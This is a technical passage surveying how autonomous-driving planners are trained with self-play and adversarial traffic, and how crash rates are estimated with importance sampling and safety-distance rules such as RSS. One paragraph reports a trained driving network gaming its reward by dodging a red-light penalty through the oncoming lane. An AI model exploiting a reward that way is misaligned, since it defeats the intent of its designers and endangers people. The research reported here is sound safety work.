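If the trouble with self-play is that the copies are too alike, a developer can make them differ. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called GigaFlow. One network drives every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian, but each has its own priorities. The method is called reward conditioning, and it works as follows:

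1. At the start of a run, the simulator gives each road user a size, a destination and a random set of weights. The weights determine how much reward or penalty it gets for things like crashing, braking hard, leaving its lane or running a red light.
2. The network receives that road user's weights as an input, along with the road layout and the positions and speeds of others nearby. It doesn't receive the others' weights or destinations.
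3. The network chooses how to change speed and direction, and the road user earns a reward calculated with its own weights.
4. Training adjusts the shared network so that, for any set of weights, it drives in the way that earns the most under them.
5. After training, the developer can choose weights that put safety first for the robotaxi, and other weights for the traffic around it. Neither requires retraining.

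The version by Sisask and colleagues shows how a weight affects driving style. A car earns 0.25 for reaching each point on its route and loses *w*(1 + 0.1*v*) for hitting another vehicle, where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *w* is a random weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second, where the crash penalty is 2*w*, can reach its next point only by forcing its way through a gap. With *w* at 1, this is worth doing only if the chance of a crash is below one in eight. The real limit is lower, because a crash also ends the car's run, so it can't earn further rewards. With *w* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, so the car gains by going even if it is certain to crash.

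The network learned these differences. Cars with a weight below 0.1 appear in about 19 per cent of possible pairings, but Sisask and colleagues found them in 49 per cent of collisions. The other car's weight made little difference, which suggests that careful drivers have limited ability to avoid collisions with reckless ones.

A weight of zero makes a driver indifferent to crashing but not eager to crash, so reward conditioning of this kind produces aggressive drivers but not malicious ones. It doesn't produce distracted drivers either, because every road user pays full attention. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore added two kinds of erratic driver. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The researchers left these drivers' experience out of the training data, so the network had to cope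 with them without learning to drive like them.

### What GigaFlow achieved

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Most of that driving was uneventful, so the software discarded the moments in which the chosen action had turned out as well as expected, about 80 per cent of the total. Feng and colleagues had found a similar step essential for teaching simulated cars to cause crashes.

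The network, trained without any human driving data, beat the best specialised planners on three established benchmarks. In one of them, the Waymax simulator, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which GigaFlow's training does not use. The network was in 187 collisions over 44,097 scenarios there. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the network was at fault and could have avoided the crash in five of them.

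Varied priorities therefore seem to provide much of what ordinary self-play lacked in BehaviorBench. The comparison is imperfect because GigaFlow also trained for ten times as many steps, each three times as long, and its developers judged who was at fault.

GigaFlow's best-known result is an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured it in a simulation where the same network drove every car and was set to prioritise safety. Those are the most favourable conditions for a self-play planner, so the figure can't be compared with human crash rates.

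Sisask and colleagues used the same method to train networks a tenth the size of GigaFlow's, with between 57 and 630 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. On a standard set of routes in the CARLA simulator, their two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against GigaFlow's 93. The network that was better at avoiding crashes hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow did. It lost most of its points for other faults, notably at red lights.

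Most of the network's red-light violations came from a difference between the rules in training and those in CARLA. In about 16 per cent of the violations the researchers inspected, however, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line in its own lane. Training in varied traffic does not teach a car the rules of the road unless the reward reflects them. The network also relied too much on cooperation from other cars. When it overtook and met an oncoming car, both sometimes stopped and neither made room.

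*SHRED* (2026) points out another limit of GigaFlow, which uses the same vehicle model to move all road users, even pedestrians. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving and its own rewards.

### Adding a little human driving

People's conventions are hard to write into a reward, but a network can pick up some of them from examples. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small imitation model on recordings and then used it to guide self-play. Training minimises

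L = L_self-play + λ × D

where L_self-play is low when the planner earns high rewards, and *D* measures how far its choices differ from those the imitation model would make in the same situation. The constant λ sets how strongly the human example counts. Because *D* applies to the situations that the planner itself reaches, the planner gets guidance even after it has strayed from the recordings.

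Thirty minutes of human driving data reduced the rate of collisions that the planner caused from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent in 10,000 new scenarios with replayed human traffic. However, the planner left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenarios instead of 0.6. With an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving, the collision rate was 1.6 per cent.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large imitation model in a similar role, because drivers that only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* objects that such methods tie the planner to the behaviour in the recordings. This limits what the planner can learn about rare drivers, because half an hour of good driving shows how people normally take turns at a junction but probably includes nobody drunk or obstructive. Human examples are therefore best used alongside varied traffic agents rather than in place of them.

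### A rule-based planner with a learned backup

Distelzweig and colleagues tried the hybrid planner in the table above, a remedy that needs fewer resources than GigaFlow's. PDM, its rule-based part, proposes 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds. It predicts where each would lead over four seconds if other road users kept their course and speed, and normally chooses the best. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play planner takes over. The software then simulates each of that planner's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the one with the best score.

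The hybrid caused collisions in 0.5 per cent of the interactive scenarios with IDM drivers, compared with 4.0 per cent for self-play alone. With cautious drivers, its collision rate was 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for self-play. With replayed human drivers, the hybrid's rate was still 14.6 per cent. It also finished fewer trips than self-play, 67 per cent compared with 80 per cent with IDM drivers, but scored higher overall because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane better.

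The hybrid improved on the self-play planner most in ordinary driving. On Val14 it scored 92.5, compared with 67 for the self-play planner, and did slightly better than PDM alone. Extending the learned part's lookahead beyond one second gradually reduced scores in the interactive scenarios, probably because the prediction leaves out other road users' reactions to the robotaxi.

### Hostile drivers and gradually harder traffic

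In adversarial training, the other drivers earn a reward when the vehicle in training does badly. This can produce the malicious behaviour missing from GigaFlow. However, hostile traffic may be too hard to learn from at the start, and it leaves out everyday situations. A curriculum starts with easy traffic and makes it harder as the vehicle improves.

Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, combined the two methods at junctions without traffic lights. A "teacher" network controlled the other cars, initially eight of them, while a "student" learned to cross using a camera and lidar. Apart from a small minimum for each weight, the teacher's reward for each car was

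(1 − K)(1 − |λ|) × own driving + K × λ × student's reward

*K* is close to 1 for a car beside the student and falls towards 0 with distance, so only nearby cars help or obstruct it. The difficulty setting λ runs from 1 to −1. At 1, the other cars are rewarded when the student does well, and most of them stand still to let it through. Around 0, they mainly pursue their own trips, and at −1 they are rewarded when the student fails.

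The student moved to a harder level when it succeeded in more than 75 per cent of attempts and to an easier one when it succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent. The software also returned it to easier levels 30 per cent of the time to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. Abouelazm and colleagues then compared the student, at three new junctions, with an identical car trained only in CARLA's rule-based traffic.

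| Test traffic | Collisions, curriculum | Collisions, rule-based training | Success, curriculum | Success, rule-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 21% | 3% | 72% | 76% |
| Helpful (λ = 1) | 31% | 38% | 65% | 43% |
| Self-interested (λ = 0) | 53% | 53% | 45% | 47% |
| Hostile (λ = −1) | 58% | 59% | 40% | 41% |

Training against hostile drivers brought the student almost no benefit when it met them again, and a clear gain only in the easiest traffic. In rule-based traffic, the student crashed seven times as often as the car trained there, although Abouelazm and colleagues describe the student's driving in that traffic as safer. Their claim that the student is less passive has better support. The car trained in rule-based traffic tended to wait until everyone else had left the junction and ran out of time in 18 per cent of attempts, while the student never ran out of time.

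A developer can also reward traffic agents for differing from one another instead of for being hostile. In *MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), several planners drive the surrounding cars, and training rewards differences in acceleration, closeness to collision and timing of lane changes. The whole method raised an end-to-end model's driving score by more than 25 per cent on a CARLA benchmark. That gain includes the effect of training among cars that react, so it doesn't measure the value of variety alone.

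### The cost in ordinary driving

In the junction experiment, the curriculum-trained student averaged 2.2 metres per second in rule-based traffic, against 1.35 for the other car, and its more assertive driving came with more collisions. Training among reckless drivers therefore did not make the car expect recklessness everywhere and become too timid to be useful, as one might reasonably fear.

Ordinary driving did get worse, though hostile traffic may not be the reason. None of the student's levels contained CARLA's rule-based drivers, whereas the other car had trained among them. These drivers were therefore as unfamiliar to the student as IDM drivers were to the self-play planner in BehaviorBench. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the remedy is to train with plenty of ordinary traffic as well as difficult drivers.

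GigaFlow's results support that view. Its training included drivers who ran red lights, drove against the traffic, overlooked other cars or braked at random, and it still beat specialised planners in routine scenarios. Its developers deliberately impaired only a minority of the drivers, and its final weights could favour safety regardless of the traffic it had trained in. But GigaFlow had far more training than the junction student and received other cars' positions directly instead of through a camera and lidar, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

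A more cautious driving system is not necessarily safer. When Distelzweig and colleagues used their own driving styles to control the car under test, in traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the aggressive style crashed most, but the cautious style crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They attribute the cautious style's extra crashes to hesitation in dense traffic. Developers therefore need to measure collisions, completed trips and comfort in ordinary traffic after each round of training against difficult drivers, because one measure can improve while another gets worse.

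## Testing with simulated traffic that seeks out failures

Training among varied drivers can improve a planner, but the developer still has to find out what the finished planner does badly and how often that would cause a crash. Simulation can help with both. To find failures quickly, engineers use adversarial scenario generation, in which software arranges the surrounding traffic to make the vehicle fail. This makes dangerous situations far more common than they are in ordinary driving, so the share of these tests that end in a crash can't be used as a crash rate for the road.

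### Tests that only look for failures

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws in the planner of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They first worked out from the planner's code how it can switch between driving modes, such as from following a lane to turning at a junction. Their software then placed other cars around the vehicle, ran the simulation and scored how close the vehicle came to crashing, getting stuck or failing to finish its trip. It kept the highest-scoring tests, changed how the other cars moved and ran the tests again.

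The search took 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and the failures from those four disappeared. More flaws may remain, since the tests covered only 63 per cent of the decisions in the planner's code.

Apollo behaved hazardously in 2.5 per cent of the tests, but that is not its chance of failing on a trip, because the search kept returning to situations that had nearly caused a failure. A better search would have raised the percentage by finding more failures in the same software. In *KG-ASG*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), 92.6 per cent of attacks on a simulated vehicle succeeded, but the vehicle could not react because it was replaying a recorded path.

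*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate tests for basic skills and crash rate. The competency test, similar to a driving test for people, checks basic skills in set scenarios, and a single collision means failure. In the crash-rate test, the vehicle drives whole trips in simulated traffic. The testers correct the estimated rate for how often they made dangerous events happen.

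### How weighting recovers the true rate

That correction is called importance sampling. The tester works out how much more likely the events in each test were than the same events in ordinary traffic, and counts any crash for correspondingly less. The estimate is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tests, and *xᵢ* is everything the other road users do in test *i*. *C(xᵢ)* is 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 otherwise. *P(x)* is the probability of behaviour *x* in natural driving, and *q(x)* is its probability in the test. The ratio *P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)* is the weight of test *i*.

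Suppose that an aggressive cut-in happens on one trip in a million, and that the vehicle crashes in one of every ten such cut-ins and never otherwise. The true rate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ crashes per trip, so ordinary simulation would need a billion trips to produce 100 crashes. If the tester instead makes the cut-in happen on one trip in ten, 10,000 trips will contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, and the estimate is

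(100 × 10⁻⁵) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷

which is the true rate. The number of crashes typically varies by about 10 from one set of 10,000 trips to the next, so the estimate is usually within 10 per cent or so.

The method is right on average only if *q(x)* is above zero wherever a crash is possible, because otherwise some crashes can never appear in the tests. A very small *q(x)* also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the vehicle has a second weakness, just as rare and dangerous as the cut-in, that the tester does not know about and leaves at its natural frequency. The true crash rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷. The unknown situation has less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring even once in 10,000 trips, so the tester will almost always get 10⁻⁷, half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. In the rare set of tests where the situation does cause a crash, that crash has a weight of about 1.1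 and raises the estimate to 1 in 9,000, which is hundreds of times too high.

Long trips also make weighting difficult, because other drivers make hundreds of moves and the trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If a test changed the probabilities of 100 moves so that every ratio was either 0.9 or 1.1, the weights could range from 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few heavily weighted crashes would dominate the result. A good test therefore changes the probabilities of as few moves as possible.

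Early work avoided the problem by keeping the scenario short. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied importance sampling to single lane changes and estimated a crash rate from about 4,000 simulated miles instead of 47 million.

### Test traffic that learns when to attack

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues published the founding result for longer drives among many cars. Their simulated drivers normally choose each move with the probabilities found in recorded human driving. Ten times a second, the software checks whether any of them could make a move that might soon cause a crash. Usually none can, so they all drive naturally and the weight does not change. If one can, the software picks the most threatening car, and a trained network sets the probability that this car makes a hostile move, such as a cut-in. The other cars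 keep driving naturally.

Training this network met the same obstacle as their experiment in causing crashes, where 99.3 per cent of the moments held no real danger. Their remedy, dense reinforcement learning, removes uncritical moments, when nothing the other cars could do would affect the vehicle's chance of crashing, and joins up the rest. In one example, a car cut in and made the vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car used the opening to change lanes and cause a crash. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between lets the network connect the crash with the cut-in that made it possible. Removing such steps reduces the noise in training, and Feng and colleagues proved that it does not change the average direction in which training adjusts the network.

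The network that estimates crash rates earns no reward for causing crashes, and training penalises it for crashes with large weights because these make the estimate unstable. It can therefore score well by steering the traffic away from crashes that are hard to measure. When the researchers trained the network on traffic it controlled, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They solved this problem by collecting the training data from traffic in which the most threatening car made a hostile move a fixed 1 per cent of the time.

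On the two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took an average of 91,000 drives with the learned traffic instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The vehicle crashed about once in 310 drives instead of once in 6 million. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the tests. For 25-kilometre drives on a three-lane motorway, the number of drives needed fell from 1.7 million to 1,800.

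Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre motorway loop and an urban test track in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which tracked the real car's position and sent it the positions of the virtual ones by radio. The estimates reached the same 30 per cent precision after 156 tests on the motorway and 117 on the urban track. The researchers calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests at each site.

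The track trials show that the method works with a real car, but they do not measure Autoware's safety on public roads. To keep the number of laps manageable, the researchers used simplified drivers adapted from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and MOBIL. The radio link also gave the car the position of every virtual vehicle, so the tests could not reveal perception errors like the unstable classifications in the Tempe crash.

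### A fuller test of urban driving

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since combined the method with a competency test to assess city driving. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the software, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's urban track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights.

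The competency test covered 14 skills. For cut-ins, the researchers used 11,701 examples from recordings of real traffic to design 36 test cases, leaving out cases that needed almost no braking and those where a collision was unavoidable. Autoware passed the cut-in test without a collision but reacted too cautiously in 81 per cent of the cases. Overall, it failed 8 of the 14 skills. It had a collision in 79 per cent of the tests where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 56 per cent of those where another vehicle turned left. The cases were deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not show how often Autoware would crash in ordinary traffic.

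In the simulated trips, Autoware's weighted crash rate was one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The trips also revealed a previously unknown fault that made the vehicle stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed it. A single set of tests can therefore both find failures and estimate a crash rate, as long as the software records the weights. Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure does not show how safe robotaxis are.

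Recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any crashes, so the researchers had to add human error to their simulated traffic. They gave each driver a small probability of briefly overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. They then adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled official statistics. With these settings, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

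That match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had already adjusted the errors to fit crash statistics. It also concerns people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a car with nobody in it. Liu and colleagues had no real measurements of traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

### When the model of natural driving is wrong

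A weighted estimate is only as accurate as *P(x)*, the model of natural driving. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) states that an accident rate can be estimated accurately only if simulated drivers do things as often as real ones do.

In the worked example, suppose that local drivers make the aggressive cut-in on five trips in a million instead of one. The true crash rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the tester, using the old frequency in the weights, still gets 10⁻⁷. Running more tests only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Once the developer learns the true frequency, it can multiply the weights by five and recalculate the rate without repeating any tests. A developer that is unsure of the frequency can calculate the rate for several plausible values and report the range.

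Weighting crashes by their probability cannot account for behaviour that is missing from the data. Suppose nobody in the recordings overtakes a car and then brakes hard just to make it stop. The model gives that behaviour a probability of zero, so the crashes it causes get zero weight in the estimate, even if the vehicle crashes every time. The developer could make up a probability, but the estimated crash rate would then depend on that invented number.

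The frequency of malicious driving is even harder to estimate, because any measurement goes out of date once people learn how to exploit the vehicle. A simulated attack can still reveal a weakness in the vehicle, which the developer should repair or justify as acceptable. But it cannot contribute to a crash rate, and anyone who publishes such a rate should state that it excludes malicious driving.

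Common simulators also lack much of the ordinary variety of traffic. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular ones, including SUMO and CARLA, usually control other vehicles with simple rules or replay recordings. SUMO's default drivers never crash, so Feng and colleagues had to replace them with models fitted to data from two large driving studies in Ann Arbor, Michigan. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit now record each road user's speed and direction for the university's simulations. A developer planning a service in Phoenix or London would need similar data from that city.

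### Attacks that a good driver could survive

Software that searches for crashes tends to find situations where a crash is unavoidable. In the original cut-in, the other car pulled in 10 metres ahead, and braking at 1.25 metres per second squared was enough. If it pulled in 1 metre ahead at the same speeds, the robotaxi would have to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A crash in that test would not help engineers improve how the planner responds to a cut-in.

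*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate attacks that are dangerous, lifelike and avoidable. A network trained on recorded traffic first estimates how likely the attacking car is to make each of 3,969 possible moves, which combine different amounts of acceleration and turning. The software keeps only the 20 most likely, so the attacker never does anything very unusual, and picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the vehicle under test. A separate network estimates whether that vehicle could still avoid a crash if it drove as well as possible. If the chosen move would make a crash unavoidable, the software replaces it with one that wouldn't. If there is no such move, it chooses the one that comes closest to making the crash avoidable.

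The researchers tested *SaFeR* on 1,000 complex situations from Waymo's recordings. In the first round, the vehicle replayed its recorded path without reacting, and a collision meant the attack posed a real threat. In the second, a learned planner drove the vehicle, and the researchers counted how many situations it could solve. The table includes two rival methods, FREA and ADV-BMT.

| Method | Collisions when the vehicle does not react | Situations the planner solves |
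|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the escape check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

ADV-BMT caused the most collisions, but the planner could solve only a third of its situations. With the escape check, *SaFeR* caused slightly fewer collisions, but many more of its attacks were solvable. Limiting the attacker to 20 moves was also a compromise. A limit of 10 reduced the collision rate to 20.3 per cent, while a limit of 50 made the attacker's speeds much less like those in the recordings.

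The high proportion of solved situations shows that most attacks are avoidable. In the unsolved 13.5 per cent, the planner may have driven badly or the escape check may have been wrong. The check is a learned estimate, and some of its training data came from drives by the planner that the researchers used in the second round, so it may be less accurate for other planners.

Unavoidable crashes are also worth keeping when estimating a crash rate, because a cut-in that no one could survive may have been avoidable several seconds earlier. Liu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that lingers in another driver's blind spot, which makes a cut-in more likely. A simulated trip can distinguish that vehicle from one that would have dropped back, but a test that begins with the cut-in cannot. Whether the vehicle would be to blame for the crash is a separate question.

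Realism also matters in the last few seconds before impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers usually braked as the collision approached, but the attacking cars from two earlier methods mostly kept accelerating. A planner tuned against such cars could learn to expect no help from the other driver. The paper's method instead looks up a similar real crash and uses its timing to guide the simulated cars. It produced more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes in roughly the proportions found in US crash statistics. Five planners differed more clearly in these scenarios than in ordinary recorded driving.

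### Pedestrians who behave like people

An unrealistic attacker can also make a vehicle worse, if engineers adjust the vehicle to cope with it. Wang, Dogar and colleagues examined this in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), using a single car approaching a zebra crossing at 30 km/h. They compared CARLA's built-in pedestrian with a model called COMMOTIONS. CARLA's pedestrian walks towards its destination and makes only simple attempts to avoid others. COMMOTIONS simulates a pedestrian who judges the approaching car imperfectly, decides whether to cross, and takes time to start walking. Its settings vary between simulated people, and the same person does not always make the same choice.

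The car was between 6 and 18 seconds away when each pedestrian appeared. COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed before the car in about 10 per cent of tests at 6 seconds and in nearly all tests at 18 seconds, a pattern similar to that of real people. The car never hit them. The behaviour of CARLA's pedestrians did not clearly depend on the time available, and the car hit several of them.

Wang and colleagues then looked for dangerous encounters without making anyone behave strangely. They created 100 different COMMOTIONS pedestrians and searched for the arrival time that gave each one the shortest post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. It fell below their safety limit of 1.5 seconds for 8 of the 100 pedestrians, though even those 8 had close encounters only some of the time.

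Next, they adjusted the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop, separately for the eight risky encounters, for randomly chosen encounters, and for a hostile "jaywalker" program that may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. The table shows the results when each version of the car met the same 100 COMMOTIONS pedestrians.

| Braking distance adjusted for | Average time between them | Shortest time | Tests with sudden braking | Average delay to the car |
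|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like pedestrians | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like pedestrians | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Hostile jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Adjusting for jaywalkers made the car safe but overcautious, with more than twice as much sudden braking as the version adjusted for risky human-like pedestrians. The version adjusted for random encounters drove smoothly but still came too close in some encounters. Only adjusting for risky human-like pedestrians made the car both safe and smooth.

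The comparison is biased towards that version because the 100 test encounters included the eight that the researchers had used to adjust it. The experiment also had only one pedestrian, one car and one adjustable number, and the largest average delay was a quarter of a second. It shows that the choice of attacker affects how a vehicle ends up driving, but it is not yet evidence that the benefit would carry over to a city street.

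### Measuring the gap between simulation and road

Even with lifelike road users, a simulator only approximates camera images, tyre grip and the delay before the brakes respond. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these inaccuracies can mislead developers. If the simulator is easier than reality, the vehicle passes tests it would fail on the road, which gives developers false confidence. The simulator can also introduce failures of its own, so that engineers waste time repairing faults the vehicle does not have. Different simulators can give different results for the same driving system.

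The most direct check is to repeat the same scenarios in simulation and with a real vehicle. Developers need to compare the results scenario by scenario, because similar totals can come from different failures. Suppose a vehicle fails 20 of 100 scenarios in simulation and 15 on a test track. If it fails only 10 of the same scenarios in both, half of the simulated failures were false alarms and the simulator missed a third of the real ones.

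A mismatch alone doesn't show what caused it, so researchers also replace parts of the simulation with real equipment one at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, mixed reality and fully real driving to find which failures carry over from one to the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts that can each be real or simulated: the road and its conditions, other road users, sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its physical motion, and the computer and driving software. In the Michigan track trials, for example, the road, the car's motion and its software were real, but the traffic was virtual and the radio link replaced sensing, so the trials could reveal a problem with braking but not with a camera.

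Of the 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76 per cent proposed ways to reduce it, mostly through more realistic scenarios, road users and sensor data. Only 61 of the 235 measured more than one of the four things that matter: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A simulator can produce realistic-looking camera images even if nobody has shown that the simulated vehicle brakes when a real one would. The review found that even studies that measured several of these things do not establish which differences change a test's result.

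Crashes are the hardest simulator results to check, since nobody can responsibly stage thousands of them with real people. Developers can check more frequent events instead. If a simulator predicts hard braking once every 1,000 miles, test vehicles should record about 100 cases in 100,000 miles, give or take 20. A count of 200 would reveal an error in the simulator long before the first crash. Even if the count were 100, which would be reassuring about everyday traffic, the simulator could still be wrong about the much rarer behaviour that leads to serious crashes.

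## Which behaviour by other road users a vehicle must handle

Even a perfectly accurate simulator would produce some crashes that the vehicle under test could not have prevented. A robotaxi in the middle lane of a motorway, with cars in front, behind and on both sides, cannot get out of the way if one of them swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) used this case to rule out absolute safety as a goal, since a car would have to stay in the parking lot to avoid ever being surrounded.

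Testers have to distinguish crashes that reveal a failure in the vehicle from those that are bad luck. One way is to define a range of behaviour by other drivers and require the vehicle to cope with anything within it. Another is to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the same crash.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, took the first approach. Their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules:

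1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, they worked out how much space a car needs if the one in front suddenly brakes. They assumed that the car behind is speeding up at that moment, takes some time to respond and then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

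d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_own) − v_f² / (2b_lead)

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* while responding, then brakes at no less than *b_own*. The front car brakes at no more than *b_lead*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

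Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4, while the front car can brake at 8. The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the safe gap grows to about 45 metres. In the worst case, a robotaxi that had kept a gap of only 40 metres could hit it at about 6 metres per second. The robotaxi would avoid the collision if it braked at 5 metres per second squared instead of 4.

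The method comes with a proof that a rear-end collision can't happen while the gap is safe, and that as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores it or stops the car before a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for movement along a lane. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the driver in front brakes harder than *b_lead*, and no proof can rule that out.

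A higher limit makes that less likely but requires more space. With no limit, the robotaxi would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and leave a 65-metre gap, which other drivers would soon fill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values. A German rule lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, according to a presentation by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes standards.

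In the two-second cut-in, the robotaxi was travelling at 15 metres per second and the other car at 10 metres per second. With the original settings, the formula requires a gap of 33.5 metres, but the other driver left only 10 metres. Under the second rule, the other driver is responsible for the danger, but under the fifth, the robotaxi must still brake because it can. A vehicle may therefore have to handle a situation that is entirely someone else's fault.

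### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Under IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, developers should consider the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, defined as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard lists the behaviours that need a limit. When the vehicle follows another car, the limit is on how hard that car may brake. When another driver is behind the vehicle, the limits are on how hard that driver may accelerate, how gently they may brake and how long they may take to react. The situations include some rule-breaking, such as a pedestrian crossing against a signal or a driver ignoring a stop sign.

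These limits apply to how a driver moves, whatever the motive. A malicious driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared to frighten a robotaxi's passengers is within the limit used above, and the robotaxi will not hit him if it has kept its distance. If he cuts in 10 metres ahead and then brakes that hard, the robotaxi no longer has enough distance. After a half-second response, it would need to brake at almost 13 metres per second squared, which is harder than ordinary tyres allow.

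Developers have to choose the numbers themselves. A later IEEE guide describes ways to select and check them, but IEEE states that neither document guarantees the safety of the whole system. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, so a vehicle could use sensible limits and still crash because it mistook a pedestrian for a stationary object.

The definition of foreseeable is broad. Since about 1 driver in 20 is visibly handling a device, a reaction time of 2.5 seconds surely occurs at a measurable rate. Yet a robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little about such a driver behind it. IEEE's review of published measurements includes a pedestrian running speed of 12.4 metres per second, about the peak speed of a champion sprinter. A robotaxi that planned for everyone on the pavement to run that fast could hardly move.

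Limits based on recorded traffic can be more realistic, but they can also be too weak. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took the largest values they found in almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus. In 328 cases of one car following another, the car in front never braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared. If a developer used that as the limit and kept the other settings above, the safe-distance formula would give a negative number, which RSS treats as a required gap of zero. Nobody had to make an emergency stop during the recording, so its maximum is weak evidence of how hard drivers can brake.

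### Learning the limits from safe driving

Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, tried to learn limits that change with the situation. They started from a worst-case calculation called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats two cars as players in a game where one tries to cause a collision and the other tries to avoid it. The calculation finds every combination of positions and speeds from which the first car can force a collision. If that car may make any physically possible move, even driving alongside another car in the next lane counts as unsafe.

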